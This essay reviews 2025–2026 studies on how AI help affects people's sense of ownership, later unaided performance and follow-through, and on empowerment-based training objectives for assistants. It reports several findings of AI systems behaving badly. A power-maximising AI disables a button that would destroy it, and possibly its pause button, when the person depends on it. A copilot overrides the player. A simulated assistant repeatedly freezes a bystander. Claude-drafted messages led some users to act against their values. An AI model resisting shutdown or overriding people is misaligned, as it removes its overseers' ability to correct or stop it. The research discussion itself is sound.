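Chi and colleagues think the loss of ownership explains most of this, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For commitment, they estimated how much the model's authorship lowered ownership and how closely ownership and commitment were related among people in the same group, then multiplied the two. By this estimate, ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the effects on commitment, confidence and the importance people gave their goals.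 (The share can exceed 100% if the remaining influences pull slightly the other way.) None of these effects were explained by how well formed the goals were.

The estimate for what people actually did was only 32%, and its margin of error extended almost to zero. Most of the difference in their actions therefore had some other cause.

Even the 32% may be too high, because the researchers randomised who wrote the goals but could not randomise ownership. If a goal suits someone badly, she will probably disown it and neglect it, and the effect of the bad fit will then be counted as an effect of ownership. Bad fits were likely because the model had only what a person had written about her past year, in answer to questions that deliberately left goals out, while someone writing her own goals could pick something she was already planning to do. Chi and colleagues point out that people rated their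 ownership before they had a chance to act, so acting on a goal can't have made them feel they owned it, but a common cause could still explain both the ownership and the action. The links between the questionnaire answers are even weaker evidence, because the researchers measured importance by asking whether a goal "reflects what I truly want", which is close to asking whether it is one's own.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the effect is specific to AI. Nobody received goals from a human coach, and nobody could edit or refuse the goals they got. Someone given three resolutions by a sister might have felt much the same. But the random assignment does support the finding that people who received finished goals did less about them, at least by their own account.

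The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities than among people with a lot. On this evidence, a ready-made goal least suits someone who doesn't know what to aim for, even though she seems an obvious person to offer one. Chi and colleagues recommend that the assistant ask her questions and improve her own draft. They did not test this, but they describe an experiment by Schimpf and colleagues in which chatbots guided people this way. The people wrote better goals but did not become more committed to them. This kind of help may therefore avoid the harm of a ready-made goal without increasing motivation.

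### When the help stops

In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development*, the drone pilots flew faster without help after training with an adaptive coach. An assistant that simply answers questions can instead make people perform worse without help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people.

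In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first twelve, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57%, while people who had worked without AI from the start solved 74%. The group that had used the sidebar also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. Pay did not depend on the answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up.

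The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. To remove people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI sidebar could pass that test by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the group that worked alone and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

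In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before any help was available and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked examples, which they removed when the AI group lost its help. This time the two groups lost similar shares of their members. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the other group 77%. This gap of 6 percentage points was statistically significant but smaller than the 17-point gap on the same problems in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

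Missed practice could explain a good part of those 6 points. The unaided group had just worked through eleven similar problems, one of which was repeated in the test. A person who copied the answers did not get that practice. Missing it is a loss for a student who wants to learn fractions, but it is less alarming than if 15 minutes with a chatbot had damaged a skill she already had.

Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But people chose how to use the AI, and the researchers say that the difference is not necessarily causal. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% of the unaided group, although both had practised without AI.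 The most likely explanation is that people who ignore an available source of answers are better at fractions or more interested in them. Those who wanted answers may have been worse at fractions or less interested in them, and three easy problems at the start would not have revealed this.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. After five questions with AI help, people solved 76% of the next three without it and skipped 8%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 89% and skipped 1%. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips because nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Few people get much better at reading from five questions, so missed practice is a less convincing explanation here, which makes reduced effort more plausible. The evidence that AI help makes people give up sooner therefore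 rests mainly on this experiment, which had 168 people after exclusions. Some people in the AI group may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, whereas the unaided group lost only a panel of reading tips.

None of these experiments tested a backstop, meaning an assistant that helps only after the person has failed, because the volunteers could get the answer before they had tried anything. If Ben has to spoil a joint before his assistant steps in, he still gets the practice, though he may cut less carefully.

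Other experiments suggest that the kind of help and the kind of test both matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI help improved students' practice work but lowered their later unaided scores, while a version designed to tutor largely avoided this harm. The trial compared two AI designs, so it is better evidence for hints than the experiment with fraction problems.

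*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students learning to write mathematical proofs got higher homework marks when they had earlier access to AI, but found no clear evidence that they did better on new proofs without it. Students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. Less confident students also used the AI more, so the heavy users may have been struggling already. Existing differences between people might also explain the results of two other studies. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better afterwards.

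*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people diagnosed a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so they could draw on what the AI had told them, whereas the experiments with fractions and proofs required people to work out something new.

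But people don't always remember what they have just produced with AI. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computing students three short programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the search group 69%. In a quiz on the tasks immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. Fewer than half of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a single line of the code they had just handed in, compared with 85% of the search group. The ChatGPT group also finished in 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the search group, so they may have remembered less simply because they spent less time on the tasks. An assistant that coaches badly can fail to help with either the task or the learning.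 One student asked ChatGPT for questions and hints instead of solutions, but the conversation got nowhere and time ran out before the student finished the second task.

Most of these studies lasted less than an hour. Evidence over longer periods is scarcer and harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes during the same months may have contributed to the drop.

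### Whose text, whose code

People who write with AI usually feel that the text is less their own. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. Their sense of ownership, rated from 1 to 7, was about a point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the letter. They also found that the assisted writing took less effort. Because the unaided task was always an email, some of the drop in ownership may come from the kind of document.

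A second comparison avoided that problem. For a random half of the participants, the AI imitated the style of a sample of their own writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher, but they also put more of the AI's text into their documents, by about five percentage points.

Effort can have a similar effect on feelings of ownership. Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel found in an earlier experiment that people feel more ownership of an AI-written story if they write a longer prompt for it. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), they made short prompts tiresome to send. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Among the 29 participants, the typical prompt was 15 words with an ordinary button, 35 with the delay and 49 with the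 slider. Ownership scores rose from 28 out of 100 with the ordinary button to 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider.

Part of the increase probably came from the extra ideas in the longer prompts. But ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task than to how many words they wrote. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story after using the slider because "I sort of had to work for it". In another experiment, an AI suggested details to add, and people who faced the delay or the slider typically wrote about 150 words. They felt no more ownership than people who had faced the same obstacles without suggestions. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase may also have come from people growing more interested in the task.

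A better prompt changes the story, but moving a slider does not. If an assistant made Ben turn a crank while a machine cut the joints for his cupboard, he would get tired and might feel more attached to the cupboard, but he would not have used the skill he wanted to use.

The programming students estimated how much of the code they submitted was their own. The average was 45% for those who used ChatGPT and 81% for those who used web search. Answers in the ChatGPT group varied widely, as one would expect, since 15 of the 29 students had pasted in the task and accepted the result, while the other 14 had written the code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The 45% average therefore doesn't describe either way of working very well. This is still one of the few attempts to measure something like O, Ben's share in the cupboard, although it records only what the students believed.

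Control over the work does not seem to be enough to make people feel it is theirs. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over delivering food to a refugee camp. Some had only the documents. Others could also use a chatbot, a finished AI analysis organized the way professional negotiators would do it, or a version of that analysis that started empty and filled up as they directed it. AI help raised coverage of the relevant points by 3.65 percentage points, but it also made people feel less ownership of their preparation. The two structured analyses reduced ownership more than the chatbot did, even though people directed one of them.

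However, people in all four groups gave almost the same answer, between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7, when asked whether they had controlled how the work proceeded. Those who directed the analysis step by step did not feel detectably more ownership than those who received it complete. This fits the difference between wanting control and wanting to achieve something, which also complicated the robot-arm studies. A person can decide what the machine looks into and still feel that the machine did the thinking. The participants were ordinary volunteers, not negotiators, and more than half of those who entered the study were not included in the results. Completion rates also differed between the groups, which makes small differences in their results less reliable.

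### Owning what one could not have done alone

Needing AI more for a task does not always mean feeling less ownership of the result, though the earlier findings might suggest it does. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. 63% said they could definitely have done the task that did not feel like theirs without AI, compared with only 42% for the task that did.

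Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw. One had given up writing children's books because she couldn't put the pictures she imagined on paper, and AI now drew them for her. Some respondents compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work they directed. The work that respondents didn't feel was theirs was often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they could easily have done but didn't want to.

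This does not mean that needing a machine increases ownership, because people chose which tasks to describe and probably cared more about an ambitious book than about an email. The experiments mostly varied the AI's part in a task that researchers had set, whereas Wei and colleagues compared tasks that mattered to people with tasks that did not. A person's reason for doing something may affect her sense of ownership more than the amount of help she gets does.

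A strong feeling of ownership also doesn't settle what the children's book author did herself. If she wanted her story to exist with the pictures she had imagined, she used the AI well, and choosing the right drawings may have taken a good deal of judgement. But if she wanted to illustrate the book herself, she hasn't done that. She seems to have cared about the book and not about the drawing, so she had a self-performance goal for the story and an outcome goal for the pictures.

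The respondents explained clearly how they lost a sense of ownership. One had reviewed the AI's work but said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another didn't consider a program their own because they didn't understand most of the code. Bad suggestions sometimes helped, because rejecting them showed people what they wanted. An assistant might therefore do better to give the author three rough sketches to criticize instead of one polished drawing, if the author has the patience to go through them.

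The survey can suggest explanations but can't show how common they are. Wei and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, social media and university mailing lists, and only 52 people completed the survey. Many were highly educated and used AI heavily.

### Messages that people regretted

Experiments rarely show what people do with AI when something personal is at stake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person comes to believe false things about her situation, makes value judgements that are not really hers, or acts against her own values. Losing a skill does not count unless she needs it to avoid one of these, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the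 stars is not disempowered.

To protect people's privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model set aside the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical questions. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment. Models then grouped similar cases and summarised them. A single conversation seldom shows what a person values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. For example, someone who asks Claude what to text her boyfriend, sends the reply unchanged and comes back for the next one might be acting against her values or happy with the arrangement.

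Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort people's values or actions was less common, though it still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

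They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600, a person appeared to have acted against their own values after following Claude's suggestions. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. A model-written summary of these cases illustrates what people said with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not exact quotations.

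Like these people, Scanlon's husband cares about expressing his own feelings, which is why he wants to choose the anniversary present himself. A message to a partner is also meant to express the sender's feelings, and a better-worded message can fail to do that. But many of the messages had also ended in quarrels, rejection or a blocked number, and someone who has just been rejected has a motive to blame the draft. If the same words had led to a reconciliation, she might have considered them her own, or never thought about it again.

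Sharma and colleagues believe the real rates are probably higher, because people may not notice what has happened or may never go back and tell Claude. That is plausible, but rating errors could also have inflated the rates. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is good agreement on a four-level scale. Regretted or misaligned action is so rare, however, that wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of the apparent cases. The 50 or so messages are therefore better evidence that this kind of regret exists than of how often it occurs.

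In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may like being told what to do, or they may have got what they asked for. Either way, a person's satisfaction when she receives a draft doesn't reliably predict how she will feel after sending it.

### Ownership, competence, follow-through and achievement

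Between them, the experiments measure whether people feel that a result is theirs, how well they do later without help, and whether they act on a goal. None measures whether the result was the person's own achievement, which on most accounts depends on whether she brought it about through her own effort and skill.

People can feel more or less ownership of their work than their contribution justifies. The people whose AI imitated their style felt more ownership even though they contributed less of the text. If Ben's assistant secretly repaired his joints at night, he would probably still report full ownership on the questionnaire. A modest programmer who solved the hard part herself might give ChatGPT most of the credit because it found the last bug.

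Scores for later competence show how well someone does the next task, not whether they achieved the earlier one themselves. If Dora climbs her mountain in May and injures her knee in June, she can't climb it again, but she still climbed it. A student who copies a homework solution, studies it that evening and passes the exam has learned the method and may deserve her exam mark, but she didn't do the homework herself. These scores matter most to people whose goal is to learn.

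If a model gives a man the goal of running ten kilometres by April, and he trains for it and does it, he has still achieved the goal himself. Likewise, the 46.6% who acted on two or more of the model's goals took those steps themselves. But the model chose the goals, and people who want to make that choice themselves lose something even if they follow through.

Researchers could measure achievement more directly by testing whether the result would have been worse if the person had performed worse. For example, they could give the same tool to strong and weak programmers and see whether the strong ones still produced better programs. If they didn't, the tool would have taken over the part that used to depend on their skill. The study of programming students offers weak evidence of this. Scores varied less with ChatGPT than with web search (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead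 of 19), but scores near the top of a scale also have less room to vary. Several ChatGPT users lost marks because they had not given it the full instructions or the starting code, so their results still depended on them, though partly on how carefully they had copied the question.

Researchers would also need participants who have a self-performance goal. The volunteers doing fractions had agreed to solve problems for a few dollars, and there is no reason to think that many of them minded who found the answers. A study of people like Ben would have to let them bring their own projects and say beforehand which parts they wanted to do themselves. It could then randomly assign them different kinds of help, and record who made each decision and who did each piece of work. That would show whether people still did the parts they cared about, even if they later overstated or understated their share.

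## Training objectives that leave the doing to the person

Researchers can ask people beforehand which parts of a project they want to do themselves, but an assistant often has to act without knowing this. One approach is to train the assistant to increase what a person is able to do, whatever her goal is, instead of guessing the goal. The usual measure of this ability is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

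### Influence in bits

Suppose Ben stands in a hallway with two doors that open reliably, one to the garden and one to the garage. If he picks each door half the time, someone who hasn't seen his choice has one bit of uncertainty about where he will end up, as with a fair coin toss. Seeing his choice removes that uncertainty, and the reduction is called the mutual information between his action and the later state. Ben's empowerment is the largest mutual information he could produce by varying how often he takes each action. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005.

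Four reliable doors to four different places would give him two bits, and *k* of them would give him log₂ *k*. If both doors led to the garden, he would have zero bits, because nothing he did would change where he went. Unreliable doors also reduce his influence: if each led to the wrong place one time in ten, two doors would give him only 0.53 bits. If a robot carried him to a random place every morning, he might see the garden and the garage equally often, but he would have no empowerment because the destination would not depend on him.

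### Clearing the way

When heavy boxes block a hallway, a robot can move them so a person can walk through, or it can carry her to the far end. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use this example in *AvE* to distinguish helping with a task from doing it for the person. They trained assistants on a reward that combines general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, with the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

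Du and colleagues say that such an assistant clears the path instead of carrying the person. One would expect this of a robot that can't tell where she wants to go. But if the robot carried her wherever she pointed, she would have as much empowerment as if she had walked, because the formula counts any action that changes the outcome, including pointing.

In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a block on each side, and an assistant could move the blocks. They compared their empowerment assistant with one that infers the person's goal from her movements. With the goal-inferring assistant, she always reached her goal when it was one of only two candidates, taking 2.6 steps on average. She reached it in half the trials when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, and in 55% when the assistant had two candidates and both were wrong.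 In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the square she wanted. She then stood beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. With the empowerment assistant she always succeeded, but she needed 4.8 steps on average. Someone like Ann, who has said what she wants, would therefore get it more slowly from an assistant that ignores what she said.

They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that could not see the flags adjusted the player's commands. Computing empowerment took too long for live play, so the researchers instead simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points spread. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that was also rewarded for a wider spread. The second copilot steadied the craft, though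 some players noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. Players rated their control higher with it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This makes sense, since landing ends the game and the player's influence over it. The same problem arises with almost any project a person finishes. Ben's oak could become a cupboard, a bookcase or a bed, and each joint he glues rules out some of these. An assistant trained only to preserve his options would therefore have a reason to stop him from gluing the joints.

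*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example. A couple who have a child have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that therefore hinders couples from having children. The paper calls this conflict with people's own goals perhaps the main risk of the approach.

Their method reduces the problem somewhat by measuring what they call effective empowerment. This is the person's influence, added up over time, when she takes the actions she actually tends to take rather than the mixture that would give her the most influence. The method trains one model to predict later states from the current state and both players' actions, and a second to predict them without the person's action. The assistant gets a reward when the first model predicts better, because that means her action made a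 difference.

On Du's grid, the new method did about as well as the old one with two blocks and much better with five or more. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that had learned from recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new method, 39 with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 with Du's method. An assistant that moved at random scored 69, so the two rival methods mostly hindered the cook. In two other kitchens, the new method's lead over the next best was smaller (72 to 60, and 8.4 to 6.0).

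In one of these kitchens, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling a second pot that was already nearly full would have produced a soup sooner, but the assistant followed the cook's lead. That habit is attractive for someone like Ben, though no real person took part in the study.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and getting what one wants. If the person is a noisy maximiser and the calculation extends far enough into the future, the square root of her effective empowerment cannot exceed a fixed multiple of her average reward, so high empowerment guarantees her a minimum average reward. But the average is over all possible goals, spread evenly over the states of the world, so the result guarantees little to a person with one particular goal. The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on states,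 so it covers Ben's wish to build the cupboard himself only if the state records who built it.

### Stopping at the next decision

Programmers often accept a large block of code from an assistant and then have to fix the part where it guessed wrong about what they intended. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the obvious next piece of a program and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

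Their method, called Empower, needs only finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows. The method multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens and keeps the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.4. The product is 0.94 after three tokens and 0.38 after four, so the method keeps three. The assistant then trains on many such stretches, each ending where the text stops being predictable.

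In terms of empowerment, a person can't exert much influence by writing predictable words, because the mutual information between her next token and the later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token. So the machine writes the tokens that carry little influence and leaves the rest to her.

Ellis and colleagues tested this on 554 competition problems, with a larger language model standing in for the programmer. On average, their training nearly tripled the success rate compared with training on ordinary continuations. They then ran a study with 18 people, who worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the Empower assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person,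 compared with the other's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

People may have preferred the trained assistant partly because it interrupted them less often and with shorter suggestions. Comparing it with an untrained assistant whose suggestions were equally short and rare would have been a stricter test. The version people tried also used a much lower threshold than the simulation did, about 0.06 instead of 0.8. At that threshold, a stretch of text can contain three 50/50 choices in a row and still pass (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125), so the assistant had learned from examples that continued past some real decisions.

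Where the assistant stops also depends on how much information the predicting model has. Ellis and colleagues deliberately gave it only the program so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve. With the problem included, more of the text would have been predictable. A model used by one programmer for years might predict most of her design choices too, and by this rule the assistant should then make them for her. She may still want to make those choices herself, however predictable they are, as the widower did with his flat.

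Predictability also doesn't show which work a person would like to keep. Sanding is among the most predictable jobs in a workshop, but one of the woodworkers in an earlier example took up the craft for the sanding. The rule is still a sensible first guess for many people, because few of them would miss writing boilerplate code or invoices. But if Ann wanted a working program and had no interest in programming, an assistant that stopped at every decision would be a nuisance to her.

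### Counting the goals a person can reach

Mutual information says nothing about goals, although people usually think of power as the ability to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore count the goals a person could reach. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world, any of which would satisfy her. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that she would reach it if she had it, allowing for her mistakes and for how the AI itself would behave. Her power in bits is

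W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, each outcome has a V of 0.5 and contributes 0.25. The sum is then 1, and she has no power at all.

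The AI doesn't infer which goal the person has. In a small test, a simulated person stood behind a locked door, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also derive some considerate behaviour from the formula. Their AI keeps menus short because people make mistakes with long ones. If a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, the best menu has about 19 options. The AI also asks for confirmation before it acts, and it asks twice in a simple model where the person is fairly patient and gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. Her answers help the AI catch slips, but it doesn't learn from them whether she would rather do the job herself.

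### An obedient machine gives Ben great power

In one of their examples, a robot can do task A, do task B, or promise to do whichever task the person orders by pressing a labelled button. If the robot does A, the person can reach only that result and has no power. If it makes the promise and she presses the right button, she has one bit of power. The robot therefore promises, and becomes an assistant that follows instructions without guessing what people want. This is excellent for Ann, who has what Sen calls effective freedom.

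Ben's position is different. Suppose his oak could become a cupboard, a bookcase, a bed or a table, or stay a stack of boards. He has a 0.4 chance of completing whichever piece he attempts if he works alone, and a 0.8 chance with a coach. If he fails, he is left with boards. The table gives his power with ζ = 2, first when a goal specifies only the furniture and then when it also specifies who built it.

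| What the AI does | Ben's power in bits, builder not recorded | Ben's power in bits, builder recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a cupboard unasked | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves him alone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coaches him and never builds | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Builds whatever he orders | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| Builds or coaches, as he asks | 2.32 | 2.92 |

This objective rules out the worst thing the assistant could do, which is to build the cupboard unasked. But without a record of who built each piece, offering to coach Ben adds nothing once the AI builds on request, because he can already be sure of getting every piece. He would count as very powerful even if he had never cut a joint, so an AI that maximised this number would have no reason to learn to teach woodwork.

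Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, though they describe this as an intuition and do not derive it. They also suggest reducing dependence by making the AI assume that it might at some point start acting at random. If Ben's assistant assumed it would be useless a tenth of the time, coaching that left him with a lasting 0.8 chance of success would raise his power from 2.18 to 2.28 bits. The AI would then teach him, but as insurance against a breakdown, so it would teach less if it assumed it was more reliable.

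A dependent person may also find it harder to turn such an AI off. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI usually leaves the person a pause button but disables a button that would destroy it, because she would be weaker without its help. If she could do very little alone, it might disable the pause button as well. They aren't sure this is undesirable, since it happens only where it increases people's power, but someone who wants to spend a winter without the AI would be surer that it is.

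### Adding who did it

In the last column of the table, the state also records who built the cupboard. "A cupboard that Ben built" and "a cupboard that the machine built" become separate goals, and coaching raises Ben's power from 2.50 to 2.92 bits. The AI now has a reason to offer him both kinds of help and let him choose. Recording the builder fits the framework, since Heitzig and Potham already distinguish states by the promises the robot has made.

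The record also gives the AI a reason to keep quiet. If the AI counted "Edith proves her conjecture without having seen a proof" as a goal, it would wait for her to ask before showing her a proof.

However, the repair has drawbacks. The sum gives a cupboard Ben built no more weight than one the machine built. If the AI could learn only one of the two jobs, it would learn to build (2.50 bits) rather than to coach (1.83 bits). But with Ben's weights from the cupboard formula, coaching is worth 7.44 to him and having the cupboard built only 3.

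In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) turn this equal treatment into an axiom they call neutrality. A person's power may depend on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, but not on which goals they are. The supplement to their earlier paper, however, considers giving more weight to more plausible goals. That would help Ben if the AI knew that many people like to build things themselves. The AI would need only general facts about people, not about Ben, but it would no longer be ignorant of what people want.

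Somebody also has to decide how detailed the record should be. If the cupboard has twelve joints and either Ben or the machine can cut each one, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to divide the work. An AI that would follow any of them gives Ben 12 bits, whereas a guaranteed choice between the four pieces of furniture gives him only two. The AI could raise its score far more by offering strange divisions of labour than by learning to make beds. The allowance for mistakes with long menus would limit this, but it would not identify which divisions matter to anybody. Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure that an AI could compute from the structure of its world model, with little need to understand meaning, but it takes a good deal of understanding to decide whether Ben built the cupboard if the machine chose the design and he did the hammering.

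Their 2026 version gives less weight to goals that take longer to achieve, on the grounds that goals can become irrelevant over time. Suppose each day of waiting multiplies a goal's value by 0.99. If Ben is certain to finish his cupboard in 90 days, the goal's value is 0.40, which becomes 0.16 after squaring. A machine-built cupboard that arrives tomorrow scores 0.98 after squaring, so it is strongly favoured even though Ben bought the oak because he wanted a project for the winter.

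Even if the objective worked every time, it would secure only Ben's ability to build a cupboard. He might have every tool, a good coach and a free bench, and still never start. An assistant that maximised his power would have met its objective anyway, whereas one that shared his utility function would have a reason to ask whether he felt like starting. Many people would prefer the first assistant, because nagging is unpleasant and they are entitled to change their minds. But keeping options open doesn't help much if someone cares about a project and keeps putting it off. Du and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A simple combination would protect a person's options while her goal is unclear and act on the goal once she has stated it.

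### The person standing next to the user

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce somebody else's. If Ben's assistant books the only free bench at the community workshop every Saturday, Clare can't build anything there. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated rooms of five squares by five. Each room held a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

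They tried four levels of ability, with 100 random layouts for each. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

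Under their definition, any loss counts as harm, however small. An assistant whose side effects were as often good as bad would therefore harm the bystander in about half the layouts. Most of these figures aren't alarming by themselves, but the 96% is. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the two people came close. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

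The assistant also harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. An assistant that leaves the doing to its user can therefore make it impossible for someone else to act.

The researchers also trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham go further, with an objective in which no gain to someone who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. That would protect the bystander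 in the corner, though the AI would have to keep track of everyone its actions affect.

These simulations are set in tiny rooms and look only three steps ahead. They also can't represent the loss that matters most to people with self-performance goals. If a colleague's assistant settled Edith's conjecture before she did, a measure of her influence over her surroundings would hardly change.

### Testing whether assistants support agency

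Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test how assistants already in use behave, which none of these objectives shows. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willingly through one's own actions, and they test six behaviours that they think support it. A language model wrote all 500 test messages for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
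|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks a crucial fact | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A decision that rests on an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph with one false statement | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision for the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | A question, with a request not to give the answer directly | 34% |
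| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become a partner or adviser | 33% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the responses. Each response started with ten points and lost some for specified faults. In the learning tests, for example, a response lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. A panel of 468 people also marked 900 responses. o3's marks agreed with the panel's average better than individual members' marks agreed with one another, though the members disagreed a great deal.

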